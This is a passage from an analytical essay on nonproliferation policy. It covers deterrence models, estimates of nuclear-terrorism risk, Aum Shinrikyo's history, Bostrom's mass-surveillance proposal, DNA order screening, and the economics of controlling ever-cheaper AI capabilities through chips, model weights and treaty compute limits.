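These figures exclude the war's costs to everyone else. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In April the American Enterprise Institute estimated that higher fuel and fertiliser prices were costing each American household $150 a month. With about 130 million households, that is nearly $20 billion a month, so within three months the loss to consumers would exceed the Pentagon's October bill. This doesn't count the losses to Iran or to poorer countries that import oil.

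### When enforcement makes the bomb more attractive

A threat deters only if a government expects to avoid the punishment by complying. Let B be the value of the bomb to a government, P the punishment it expects if it builds one, and R the punishment it expects even if it doesn't. It will build the bomb when

B > P − R

Suppose the benefit of having the bomb, B, is 3 and the punishment for building it, P, is 5. If the government expects no punishment when it refrains (R = 0), it is better off without the bomb. If it expects sanctions or an attack worth 4 units even when it refrains (R = 4), building adds only 1 unit of punishment, which is less than the benefit, so it builds. Making the punishment harsher doesn't help if R rises by as much as P.

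Miller thinks the United States has let R rise. His CNAS paper *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) lists four governments that limited their programmes and suffered anyway, including those of Iraq, Libya and Iran. Iraq dismantled its weapons but remained under sanctions until the United States invaded. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Iran was keeping to a 2015 agreement that limited its enrichment when the first Trump administration withdrew in 2018 and brought back sanctions.

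The fourth is North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations. The freeze lasted eight years, but the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, and North Korea secretly began enriching uranium, which Miller says violated the spirit of the deal. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, as the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. North Korea then left the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006. Its officials have since cited Iraq and Libya as proof that a country that disarms invites attack.

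They would probably say so in any case, because it justifies keeping the bomb. North Korea was separating plutonium by the early 1990s, long before the United States overthrew Saddam or Gaddafi, so those wars can't explain why its programme began. Its secret enrichment suggests that it wanted to keep the option of a bomb while the deal held. But it did stop making plutonium for eight years when it had something to gain, so its demand for the bomb doesn't seem to have been fixed. The evidence supports the claim that what happened to other governments made North Korea harder to persuade, but not that enforcement created its programme.

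Later sanctions didn't reverse the programme either. Ford describes increasingly severe UN measures between 2006 and 2017, a period in which North Korea carried out six nuclear tests. Force was hardly an option, because North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul within minutes if the Clinton administration had bombed the plutonium plant, as it considered doing in 1994. A government comparing North Korea with Iraq could conclude that it should build enough military strength to deter an attack before anyone discovers its nuclear programme.

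Researchers have often measured only whether a threat or an attack worked. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, also considers the risk of provoking a dangerous reaction. Miller proposes lowering R by delivering sanctions relief quickly, involving Congress so that the next president is less likely to abandon a deal, and putting the nuclear question ahead of other disputes.

### Has prevention done more harm than the bomb?

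In April 2026 a congressman asked Hegseth what the Iran war would cost American families, and Hegseth replied by asking what an Iranian bomb would cost. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, has long given an unusual answer to such questions, arguing in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have killed more people than the spread itself. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes Mueller's view that the consequences of the spread have been "remarkably limited, perhaps even imperceptible".

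Mueller's main evidence is Iraq. In 1999 he and Karl Mueller wrote that the sanctions there might have contributed to more deaths than all weapons of mass destruction in history. That claim relied on mortality estimates that later research has badly weakened. The 2003 war is stronger evidence for his argument.

The claim is hard to dispute as a count of deaths so far. Only the first country to have the bomb has used it in an attack, so countries that acquired it later have killed nobody in nuclear attacks. Even a small preventive war kills more people. Nuclear weapons may have made some conventional fighting more likely, such as the 1999 war between India and Pakistan, but that war killed far fewer people than the war in Iraq.

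The best reply is that the comparison leaves out the harm that prevention averted, which nobody can observe and which could be far larger. Dalton (2026) calls past efforts to limit the spread remarkably effective, with a few exceptions such as Israel, India and Pakistan. Fuhrmann thinks Miller's book implies that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today without American policy. Each additional nuclear power would create more chances for war, accident or theft. A policy that caused 200,000 deaths would still save lives on balance if it reduced by more than one percentage point the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 20 million people.

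Much depends on whether one new nuclear power leads to others. China tested a bomb in 1964. India followed in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, both partly with a neighbour in mind. In 1963 American analysts thought India probably wouldn't respond to a Chinese test with its own programme, but after the test they thought it more likely than not that India would seek the bomb. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow quickly if Iran built a bomb. But Coe, in his review of Miller, points out that most other countries still held back after six had the bomb, so the effect can't be very strong. Miller's evidence that American pressure works is also evidence that the United States could have stopped the spread partway.

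Historians know that Iraq had no nuclear programme for the 2003 war to stop, and archives may yet show how seriously other governments considered building the bomb. But historians can't find out how many countries would have built it without enforcement, or whether any of them would have used it. Mueller's claim and the reply to it can also both be partly right, because they may be about different policies. Treaties, alliances and inspections probably account for much of the proliferation that was averted, while most of the deaths came from two decades of war and sanctions in Iraq.

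Supporters of preventive war would argue that measures short of war work only because the threat of force backs them. Their best example is Libya, which renounced its programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq. But Libya had been negotiating for years to get sanctions lifted, and the seizure of the ship BBC China two months before the announcement had exposed its centrifuge purchases. Even if fear of invasion did tip the decision, Gaddafi's fall in 2011 is now one of North Korea's reasons for refusing to disarm.

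## Stopping terrorists and lone individuals

Sanctions and air strikes can deter only those who have something to lose. A government wants to protect its trade, territory and survival, but a person who expects to die in an attack may not care about any of these.

In the inspection game, the chance of detection deters a violator when it exceeds G/(G + L), where G is his gain from success and L is his loss from capture. Suppose an attacker values success at 10. If he would lose 90 by being captured, a chance just over 10 percent is enough to deter him. If he would lose only 1, the chance must exceed about 91 percent. If he doesn't mind prison or death, L is zero and he will try unless failure is certain. If he sees death as martyrdom, L is negative, and even certain failure may not deter him.

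A low chance of success can discourage some people whom the threat of punishment can't. A terrorist group has limited money and recruits, so it may prefer ordinary bombs if a nuclear plot will almost certainly fail. Low odds are less of a deterrent to a lone individual who risks only his own time.

Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is the group of people who would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly. Their motives vary, and he mentions ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He expects the idea of such an attack to be familiar everywhere after the first one.

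The danger depends on how many of these people can also get the weapon. If N is the population, r the share in the residual and c the share able to make the weapon, the expected number is

N × r × c

If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were willing to use a destructive technology and one in 10,000 were able to, the expected number who were both would be 0.8. If one in ten were able to, it would be 800. This calculation assumes that willingness and ability are unrelated. Long scientific training may filter out some unstable people, but a group can also recruit people with the skills its leader lacks.

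### Estimates of nuclear terrorism

Allison's plan for preventing nuclear terrorism concentrates on locking up or removing all fissile material. But this requires guarding more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, as well as the plutonium, without a single failure.

Michael Levi, a physicist who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism*, thinks defences can be useful without being perfect. He treats guards, border checks, informants and technical difficulties as one system that plotters have to defeat. A plot with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of ten obstacles has only about an 11 percent chance of clearing them all.

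Mueller is much more dismissive of the danger. He counts 20 obstacles to a plot, and if the chance of overcoming each were 50%, a plot would succeed less than once in a million attempts. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, he considers three ways terrorists might get a bomb. He argues that a government is unlikely to give them one, because investigators might trace it back and the terrorists might use it on the wrong target, possibly the government itself. Anyone who stole a finished bomb would face a worldwide hunt and might not be able to set it off. A group that built its own would have to bribe insiders and middlemen, any of whom could betray it or sell it useless material.

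Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, reaches a far higher figure. He supposes that two groups in the world are capable of an attempt and that each has a 30 percent chance of making one in a given year. That gives six attempts per decade. Each attempt follows one of four routes:

| Route to the bomb or its material | Chance a group chooses it | Chance it works |
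|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 20 percent chance of getting the material or a bomb. Bunn then allows a 40 percent chance of turning it into a working weapon and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it, which makes 5.6 percent per attempt. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is therefore

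1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ ≈ 29%

Bunn offers these inputs as one plausible example and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of building the weapon lowers the ten-year figure to 8 percent. His original result matches the average answer in a 2005 survey of 85 security experts, who put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29.2 percent, according to CBS News. The agreement doesn't confirm the model, because the experts had no better data than he did, and about a fifth of them didn't expect terrorists to be the attackers.

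### Where the gap comes from

Putting different chains of obstacles into the model, while keeping six attempts per decade, shows how sensitive it is:

| Chain | Chance per attempt | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten obstacles, 80% chance at each | 11% | 49% |
| Bunn's example | 5.6% | 29% |
| Twenty obstacles, 80% at each | 1.2% | 7% |
| Ten obstacles, 50% at each | 0.1% | 0.6% |
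| Twenty obstacles, 50% at each | 0.0001% | About 1 in 175,000 |

If plotters had an 87 percent chance of overcoming each of Mueller's 20 obstacles, their overall chance of success would match Bunn's 5.6 percent. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 50,000 mostly because Mueller assumes roughly even odds at every step and Bunn assumes fairly competent terrorists. Nobody has data that could settle which assumption is closer to the truth. A group that has already managed the hardest steps has shown unusual ability, so even odds at all the remaining ones are probably too low. On the other hand, Bunn treats building the weapon as a single step with a 40 percent chance of success, which may hide several ways to fail.

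*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism that range from one in three billion to more than one in two. This range slightly overstates the disagreement. Allison's "more likely than not" referred to the decade after 2004, and a 50 percent chance over ten years is about 7 percent a year. Mueller's one in three billion appears to be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, since overcoming 20 obstacles with a one-in-three chance at each gives about that number. Even so, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

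Downes and Hobbs conclude that any such number is misleading. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning there is too little relevant data to sensibly put a probability on it. Bunn's figures for the black market, for example, rest on two groups, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which got what it wanted. They also object that a chain of fixed probabilities treats terrorists like parts of a machine. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and the death toll hardly changed. So an analyst who has to enter the probability that terrorists will choose the black market is assuming what the model should explain.

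They still think models are useful because they make people say where they disagree. Bunn's model can also compare policies, though his own example needs a correction. He calculates that a counterterrorism effort that eliminates 20 percent of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed would cut the ten-year risk from 29 to 9.4 percent. He seems to have used the yearly risk of 3.4 percent instead of the 5.6 percent risk per attempt. With the right figure, the effort roughly halves the ten-year risk, to about 15 percent.

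### What the record can tell

No terrorist has detonated a nuclear weapon, so some forecasts now look too pessimistic. Allison warned in 1995 of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended. Jeffrey Lewis, writing on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), criticised a claim that the risk was 20 percent a year. He would have put it at about 2 percent, which he still considered very dangerous.

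The table shows how likely it was, under each estimate, that the world would get to late 2026 without an attack.

| Estimate | Years since | Chance of no attack so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year, the claim Lewis criticised | 19 | 1% |
| Allison, at least 50% per decade | 22 | At most 22% |
| Bunn's example, 3.4% a year | 20 | 50% |
| Lewis, about 2% a year | 19 | 68% |
| Mueller's 20 even chances | Any | Almost 100% |

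The record is strong evidence against 20 percent a year, some evidence against Allison's figure, and little evidence against Bunn's. Someone who found Bunn's example and Mueller's equally believable in 2006 should now favour Mueller's by two to one, a modest shift after twenty years.

Even that may be too generous to the sceptics, because governments spent billions of dollars on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016 alone. Allison's 2004 forecast explicitly described what would happen if they carried on as before. If the spending worked, a high estimate could have been right when its author made it.

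Failed and partial attempts are more informative than the absence of an explosion. *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn and Wier, 2005) reports that al-Qaeda repeatedly tried to buy nuclear material and recruit weapon scientists, and that there had been 18 confirmed seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 2003 a Russian court heard that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2008), a Senate testimony, describes how two armed teams attacked the Pelindaba site in South Africa, which held hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. One team got inside and shot a worker in the emergency control centre, but left without any uranium, and nobody knows what it wanted.

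As of 2006, Bunn knew of no confirmed case in which terrorists attacked a site or shipment clearly to steal nuclear material. He found this puzzling, because some research reactors fuelled with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. The simplest explanation is that very few groups have seriously tried. That would lower the risk, but it would also mean the defences have had little testing.

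### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, did seriously try, mostly with germs and nerve gas. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world war was coming. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. Its wealth, estimated at between several hundred million and about a billion dollars, came from donations, members' property and businesses that included a chain of discount computer shops. It recruited young scientists, including a virologist and a talented chemist, and gave them their own laboratories.

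The sect's biological programme failed. From 1990 members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin from vehicles in and around Tokyo, and nobody fell ill. In the summer of 1993 they spent days spraying anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, and scientists who later examined a sample found a veterinary vaccine strain that is practically harmless to people. The sect also bought a sheep station in Australia, where members looked for uranium, but its nuclear plans made little progress.

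The sect had more success with nerve gas. The chemist made small amounts of sarin in 1993, and the sect then built a factory, hidden behind a shrine, that was supposed to produce tens of tonnes. Leaks and breakdowns kept it from ever running properly. In June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule against the sect in a land dispute. The attack eventually killed eight people.

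On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo carried bags of hurriedly made, impure sarin onto Tokyo subway trains and punctured them with umbrella tips. The attack killed 14 people, including one who died of her injuries in 2020, and more than 5,000 sought treatment. Terrorists who bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004 killed more than 190 people with far less money and chemistry.

The police had many chances to stop the sect earlier. In 1989 its members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer working against it, along with his wife and baby son. Investigators found an Aum badge in the family's home but treated the case as a disappearance for years. Local police forces shared little information. Officers were wary of investigating a registered religion, and Japan had no law against making sarin. After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning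 and whose wife was among the victims. In late 1994 they found traces of sarin in soil near the sect's compound. They planned a large raid for 22 March 1995, but Asahara expected the raid and ordered the subway attack partly to disrupt it.

Aum's failures suggest that skill is a real barrier, especially in biology. Its scientists had money, privacy and about five years, but still failed to make an effective biological weapon. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members in prison, attributed much of this failure to a lack of hands-on experience. Making chemical weapons, at least in small quantities, depended less on such experience.

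Aum is only one group, though, and some of its mistakes were avoidable. A better choice of strain might have changed the outcome in 1993. Aum could also keep trying, which a long chain of obstacles is meant to prevent, because nobody recognised its failed attacks as attacks. It made more than a dozen attempts with chemical or biological agents before the police moved in. If the police had investigated the smell on that roof, they could have ended the programme two years earlier.

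### Watching everyone

If a weapon became so easy to make that skill no longer mattered, police would have to stop nearly every member of the apocalyptic residual before they acted. Bostrom describes a system that could do this, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's system, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag would send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI would classify what the wearer was doing and what was nearby. If something looked suspicious, the feed would go to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People could take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software would blur intimate body parts and could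 hide faces until an investigator needed them, and other monitors would watch the officers. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

Bostrom says that if the price of monitoring fell to around $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The $140 is a condition in his argument, not an estimate of what the system would cost. For today's 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year, just under 1 percent of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019, when the article appeared, the share was about 1.2 percent by that measure. His claim held then only if one adjusted world output for lower prices in poorer countries, which makes it considerably larger.

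Staff costs could exceed this budget. If the software sends officers one minute of video per person per day, watching it would take about 17 million officers working eight hours every day. At $10,000 a year each, with no allowance for days off, they would cost $170 billion a year, or about $21 per person. With ten minutes of video per person, the officers alone would cost $1.7 trillion a year, well over the budget.

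Bostrom expects savings to offset the cost of almost total surveillance, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons. Those savings depend on how well the system distinguishes criminals from everyone else.

### False alarms

Among 8 billion people, one plotter per million is 8,000 plotters. Suppose a test catches all of them and is wrong about only 0.1 percent of innocent people. It still flags 8 million innocents, so fewer than one in a thousand of the people it flags is a plotter. In general, if the test catches a share s of plotters and wrongly flags a share f of innocents, the chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

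rs / [rs + (1 − r)f]

where r is again the share of plotters. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, f would have to be about one in a million. And this is for a single test. Software that judged everybody afresh every day, with the same error rate, would flag about 8 million innocents a day, though many would be the same people.

A second check can narrow the list. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the number of innocent people flagged falls from 8 million to about 8,000. But the mistakes probably are related, because a chemistry teacher who buys solvents and works late in a shed may look suspicious to both checks.

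The test could also miss some plotters. If it catches 99 percent of them, 80 remain free, which is too many if any one of them could release a pathogen that kills billions. A more sensitive test would catch more plotters but would usually flag more innocent people too.

How many false alarms people would tolerate depends on what happens to those flagged. A short video call to 8 million people would be a nuisance, but imprisoning them would be much more serious. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. The test above is far too inaccurate even for this policy, since it flags a thousand innocent people per plotter. He suggests that governments could instead require tags only for people on a watch list,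 but someone would have to draw up the list, and it would miss plotters with no record.

### The danger of the cure

Anyone who controlled such a system could use it against critics and rivals. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. People who believe everything they do is recorded might also become bland and cautious. The harm could last, because people under constant surveillance would find it very hard to organise against a bad government.

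He adds a similar worry about strong global governance, which his argument also supports. Every country would have to take part, since a pathogen released in a country that refused could spread everywhere. But a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow experiments that could show people a better way. Today people can compare countries and sometimes flee from one to another.

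Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while the system would take years to build. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it. This safeguard is sensible, but it relies on those parties staying independent after a government changes hands or a crisis frightens all of them at once.

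The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias), doubts that the danger is growing. He had yet to see a data series for guns, germs, hacking or anything else showing that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people believe it does. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who also found no strong trend. By one index of theoretical lethality, a rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also worries that extreme but unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, because others could invent equally extreme ones in which the disaster is too much government.

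History provides only limited evidence about this risk. A steady trend toward greater harm would be alarming, but the absence of one doesn't rule out a single discovery that suddenly makes mass destruction easy. Bostrom worries about such a discovery, though he has no strong evidence for one either.

The number of people who want mass death is just as uncertain, and one in a million is a guess. Mueller thinks terrorist groups have shown only limited interest in nuclear weapons, and most killers, including most terrorists, seem to have had smaller aims than ending civilization. If the true figure is one in a billion, there are eight such people in the world. Surveillance would then be much less necessary, and it would flag a million innocent people for every plotter, a thousand times as many as if the figure were one in a million. However, eight would still be too many if a single person could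 destroy everything.

Bostrom leaves open whether the protection would be worth these dangers. He says the strength of the case for such powers depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and a camera around everyone's neck would unavoidably give governments much more power than that.

### Screening DNA orders

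As a first step, Bostrom suggests much narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and closer checks on customers in biotechnology. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must already vet the people with access to them. DNA synthesis screening, one of the most developed narrow measures, applies to companies that make DNA to order.

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company and receives the molecule by post. A company that screens orders compares each one with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee reviews the order and the customer. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus, so the company can ask about the project and confirm that the institution exists. It then fills or refuses the order, and may tell the authorities.

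False alarms matter much less in DNA screening than under the Panopticon. Only people who order DNA are checked, and a mistake usually means some paperwork and a few days' delay for an innocent customer. Suppose a company gets 100,000 orders a year and its software flags 1 percent of them. If an employee paid $80 an hour spends an hour reviewing each flagged order, the reviews cost $80,000 a year, or 80 cents per order received. Free screening software is available, so this labour is probably the main expense. But as DNA gets cheaper, the reviews make up a larger share of the price, which gives companies that screen carelessly an advantage.

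Much of the industry screens voluntarily. Several large companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and it has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. But a customer refused by one company can try another. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system in 2023, most of the companies they approached filled orders that should have raised questions.

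Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen. It was due to take effect in the spring of 2025. That May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

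Compulsory screening would still leave gaps. The software flags orders that resemble known dangerous sequences, so its makers have to keep updating it as scientists learn to design new sequences. A customer with respectable credentials may lie about the purpose of an order. Someone who gets a pathogen from nature or a laboratory freezer doesn't need to order DNA. But screening doesn't have to stop every attempt by itself, because an attacker who has the biological material must still turn it into a weapon, which Aum's scientists found difficult.

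Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on the spot. Bostrom would prefer that a few closely monitored companies sell synthesis as a service, so that not everyone could own a machine. The 2024 American framework was milder and asked the machines' manufacturers to screen as well. A regulator can inspect a few dozen companies fairly easily, but would find it much harder to track thousands of machines after their first owners resell them.

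## When the forbidden capability keeps getting cheaper

AI has the same problem as benchtop DNA machines, but it develops faster. An ability that only one company can afford to develop this year may be within reach of thousands of people a few years later. Advanced chips did fairly well on the earlier test for denial, except that the number needed for a given ability shrinks over time, which may determine how long any control on AI lasts.

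### The frontier and a fixed capability

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can target either the frontier, meaning whatever the best current system can do, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Training the best system costs more every year because companies keep building larger ones, but once somebody has reached a given capability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.

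Terrorists need only a system that is good enough, not the best one. Toner asks readers to imagine that a small nuclear bomb needed less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first governments could track large stocks of uranium and the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Real bombs haven't changed like this, but Toner says that an AI task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

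*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the same process among developers with different budgets. As training methods improve, the richest developer reaches a new capability first, and a developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, after the richest has moved on to something better. A country can therefore keep its lead indefinitely and still fail to stop others from gaining a particular dangerous capability.

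### How much delay a control buys

Suppose a capability costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, so that after t years it is C/fᵗ. A control that makes the capability m times as expensive raises this to mC/fᵗ. Someone with a budget B can afford it after ln(C/B)/ln f years without the control and after ln(mC/B)/ln f years with it. Subtracting one from the other removes B, so the delay in years is

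ln m / ln f

If the cost of a capability falls fivefold a year, controls that double the cost delay its fall to any given level by about five months. Controls that make it a hundred times as expensive delay this by less than three years. Without controls, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 after about 4.3 years.

A control that raises the price of a capability delays rich and poor buyers by the same amount of time, provided neither can afford the capability yet. But it doesn't delay anyone who can already afford the higher price.

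The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Most are rates of decline in training compute, the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level, so treating them as declines in cost is an approximation.

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Delay from doubling the cost | Time from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 8 months | 6.6 years |
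| 4× | A 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 5× | The example above | 5 months | 4.3 years |
| 16× | One analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 60× | The top of the published range | 2 months | 1.7 years |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three of the lower estimates are close to one another. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the prices companies charge for running models. It finds that these prices fall about 3× a year after removing the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3× a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A threefold yearly saving in compute is therefore nearly a fourfold saving in money.

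The higher figures come from studies of how cheaply later developers can match a level that others have already reached, which is closer to what matters for proliferation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts a rate of about 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2× and 200×. Doubling the cost would delay later developers by a full year at the 2× rate, but by less than seven weeks at 200×.

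Better data may not narrow this range soon. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale.

The published rates may also overstate progress for a group with a small computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes that the measured gains would have been much smaller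 if compute had not grown. If a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 20 in a giant data centre but only 2 on a few chips, a terrorist group gets the factor of 2. This is a reason for some optimism about controls, but it matters less if the group can download a finished model instead of training one.

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of ordinary progress. A jump that large would cancel the whole delay from a control that doubled or even quintupled the cost.

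### More buyers every year

Falling costs also increase the number of actors a regime has to stop. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, the number who want the capability outgrows the number the regime is prepared to tolerate. The burden of stopping the rest may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain, so controls can weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

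An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose ten actors would pay at least $100 million for a capability, 100 would pay at least $10 million, 1,000 would pay at least $1 million, and so on. The regime accepts ten users and has $500 million a year to stop the others, at $1 million each. If the cost of acquiring the capability starts at $100 million and falls fivefold a year, the regime reaches its limit after about 2.4 years, when 510 actors are willing to pay for it. Doubling either the acquisition cost or the enforcement budget adds about five months.

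Making enforcement costs grow more slowly with the number of actors helps far more. If costs rose only with the square root of the number of excess actors, so that four times as many cost twice as much to stop, the same budget would last about 6.3 years. An inspectorate that has to visit every buyer can't achieve this, but one that works through a few cloud companies might come closer. Sytsma also recommends forms of enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

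Sytsma finds that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once. In the example above, the regime fails because the capability keeps getting cheaper, the cost of enforcement rises with the number of actors, and the budget doesn't keep up. Sytsma finds that policy can influence the last two, but a government can't do much about the first unless it restricts research.

Higher prices can also push users toward ungoverned access. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between governed and ungoverned access, and examines when changing the relative cost fails to reduce proliferation or makes it worse. For example, a small software firm might use a supervised AI service until new identity checks make it expensive, then switch to a free model that nobody monitors. If enough customers did this, suppliers of unmonitored models would have more reason to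 improve them.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

The best-known proposal for AI nonproliferation comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states by controlling chips, securing models and adding safeguards.

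Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report every resale. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras could watch between visits. Unlike uranium, a chip could also work out its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to travel from known landmarks, then shut down if it had left the permitted country. It could also require regular electronic authorisation, or refuse to connect to unapproved chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to be imperfect but to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver.

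The next step is to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's supervision and remove its safeguards. Once weights are published, nobody can reliably take them back. The proposal includes vetting staff, limiting who can reach the weights, and an international agreement not to publish models as capable as an expert virologist. It aims to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders rather than the most capable states, because keeping those states out could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. Even this easier standard takes a lot of work. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, and describes them as feasible within six to twelve months.

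Companies that run AI models for customers can check who those customers are, filter questions and answers, and train the models to refuse help with weapons. As with the screening of DNA orders, a refused customer can go elsewhere, even to a downloadable model.

Hendrycks and colleagues support their focus on chips by citing a correlation above 95 percent between training compute and benchmark performance. That is a good reason to watch large clusters for tracking the frontier, but it doesn't show that a given dangerous capability will keep needing a large cluster. Toner thinks export controls can realistically limit how many organisations can build frontier systems, but are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

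Withholding weights also affects some actors much more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a well-funded actor may have substitutes, while a poorer one has to wait. That may be the right result for preventing terrorism, since poorly funded groups are among the intended targets. But small hospitals and researchers who could use an open model for defence have to wait too.

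### A halt at the frontier

Some people who worry mainly about losing control of superintelligence want something stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt AI progress, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed at worldwide membership, because if America halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

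The treaty would regulate training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model freely.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid new training runs of a size that companies had completed by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

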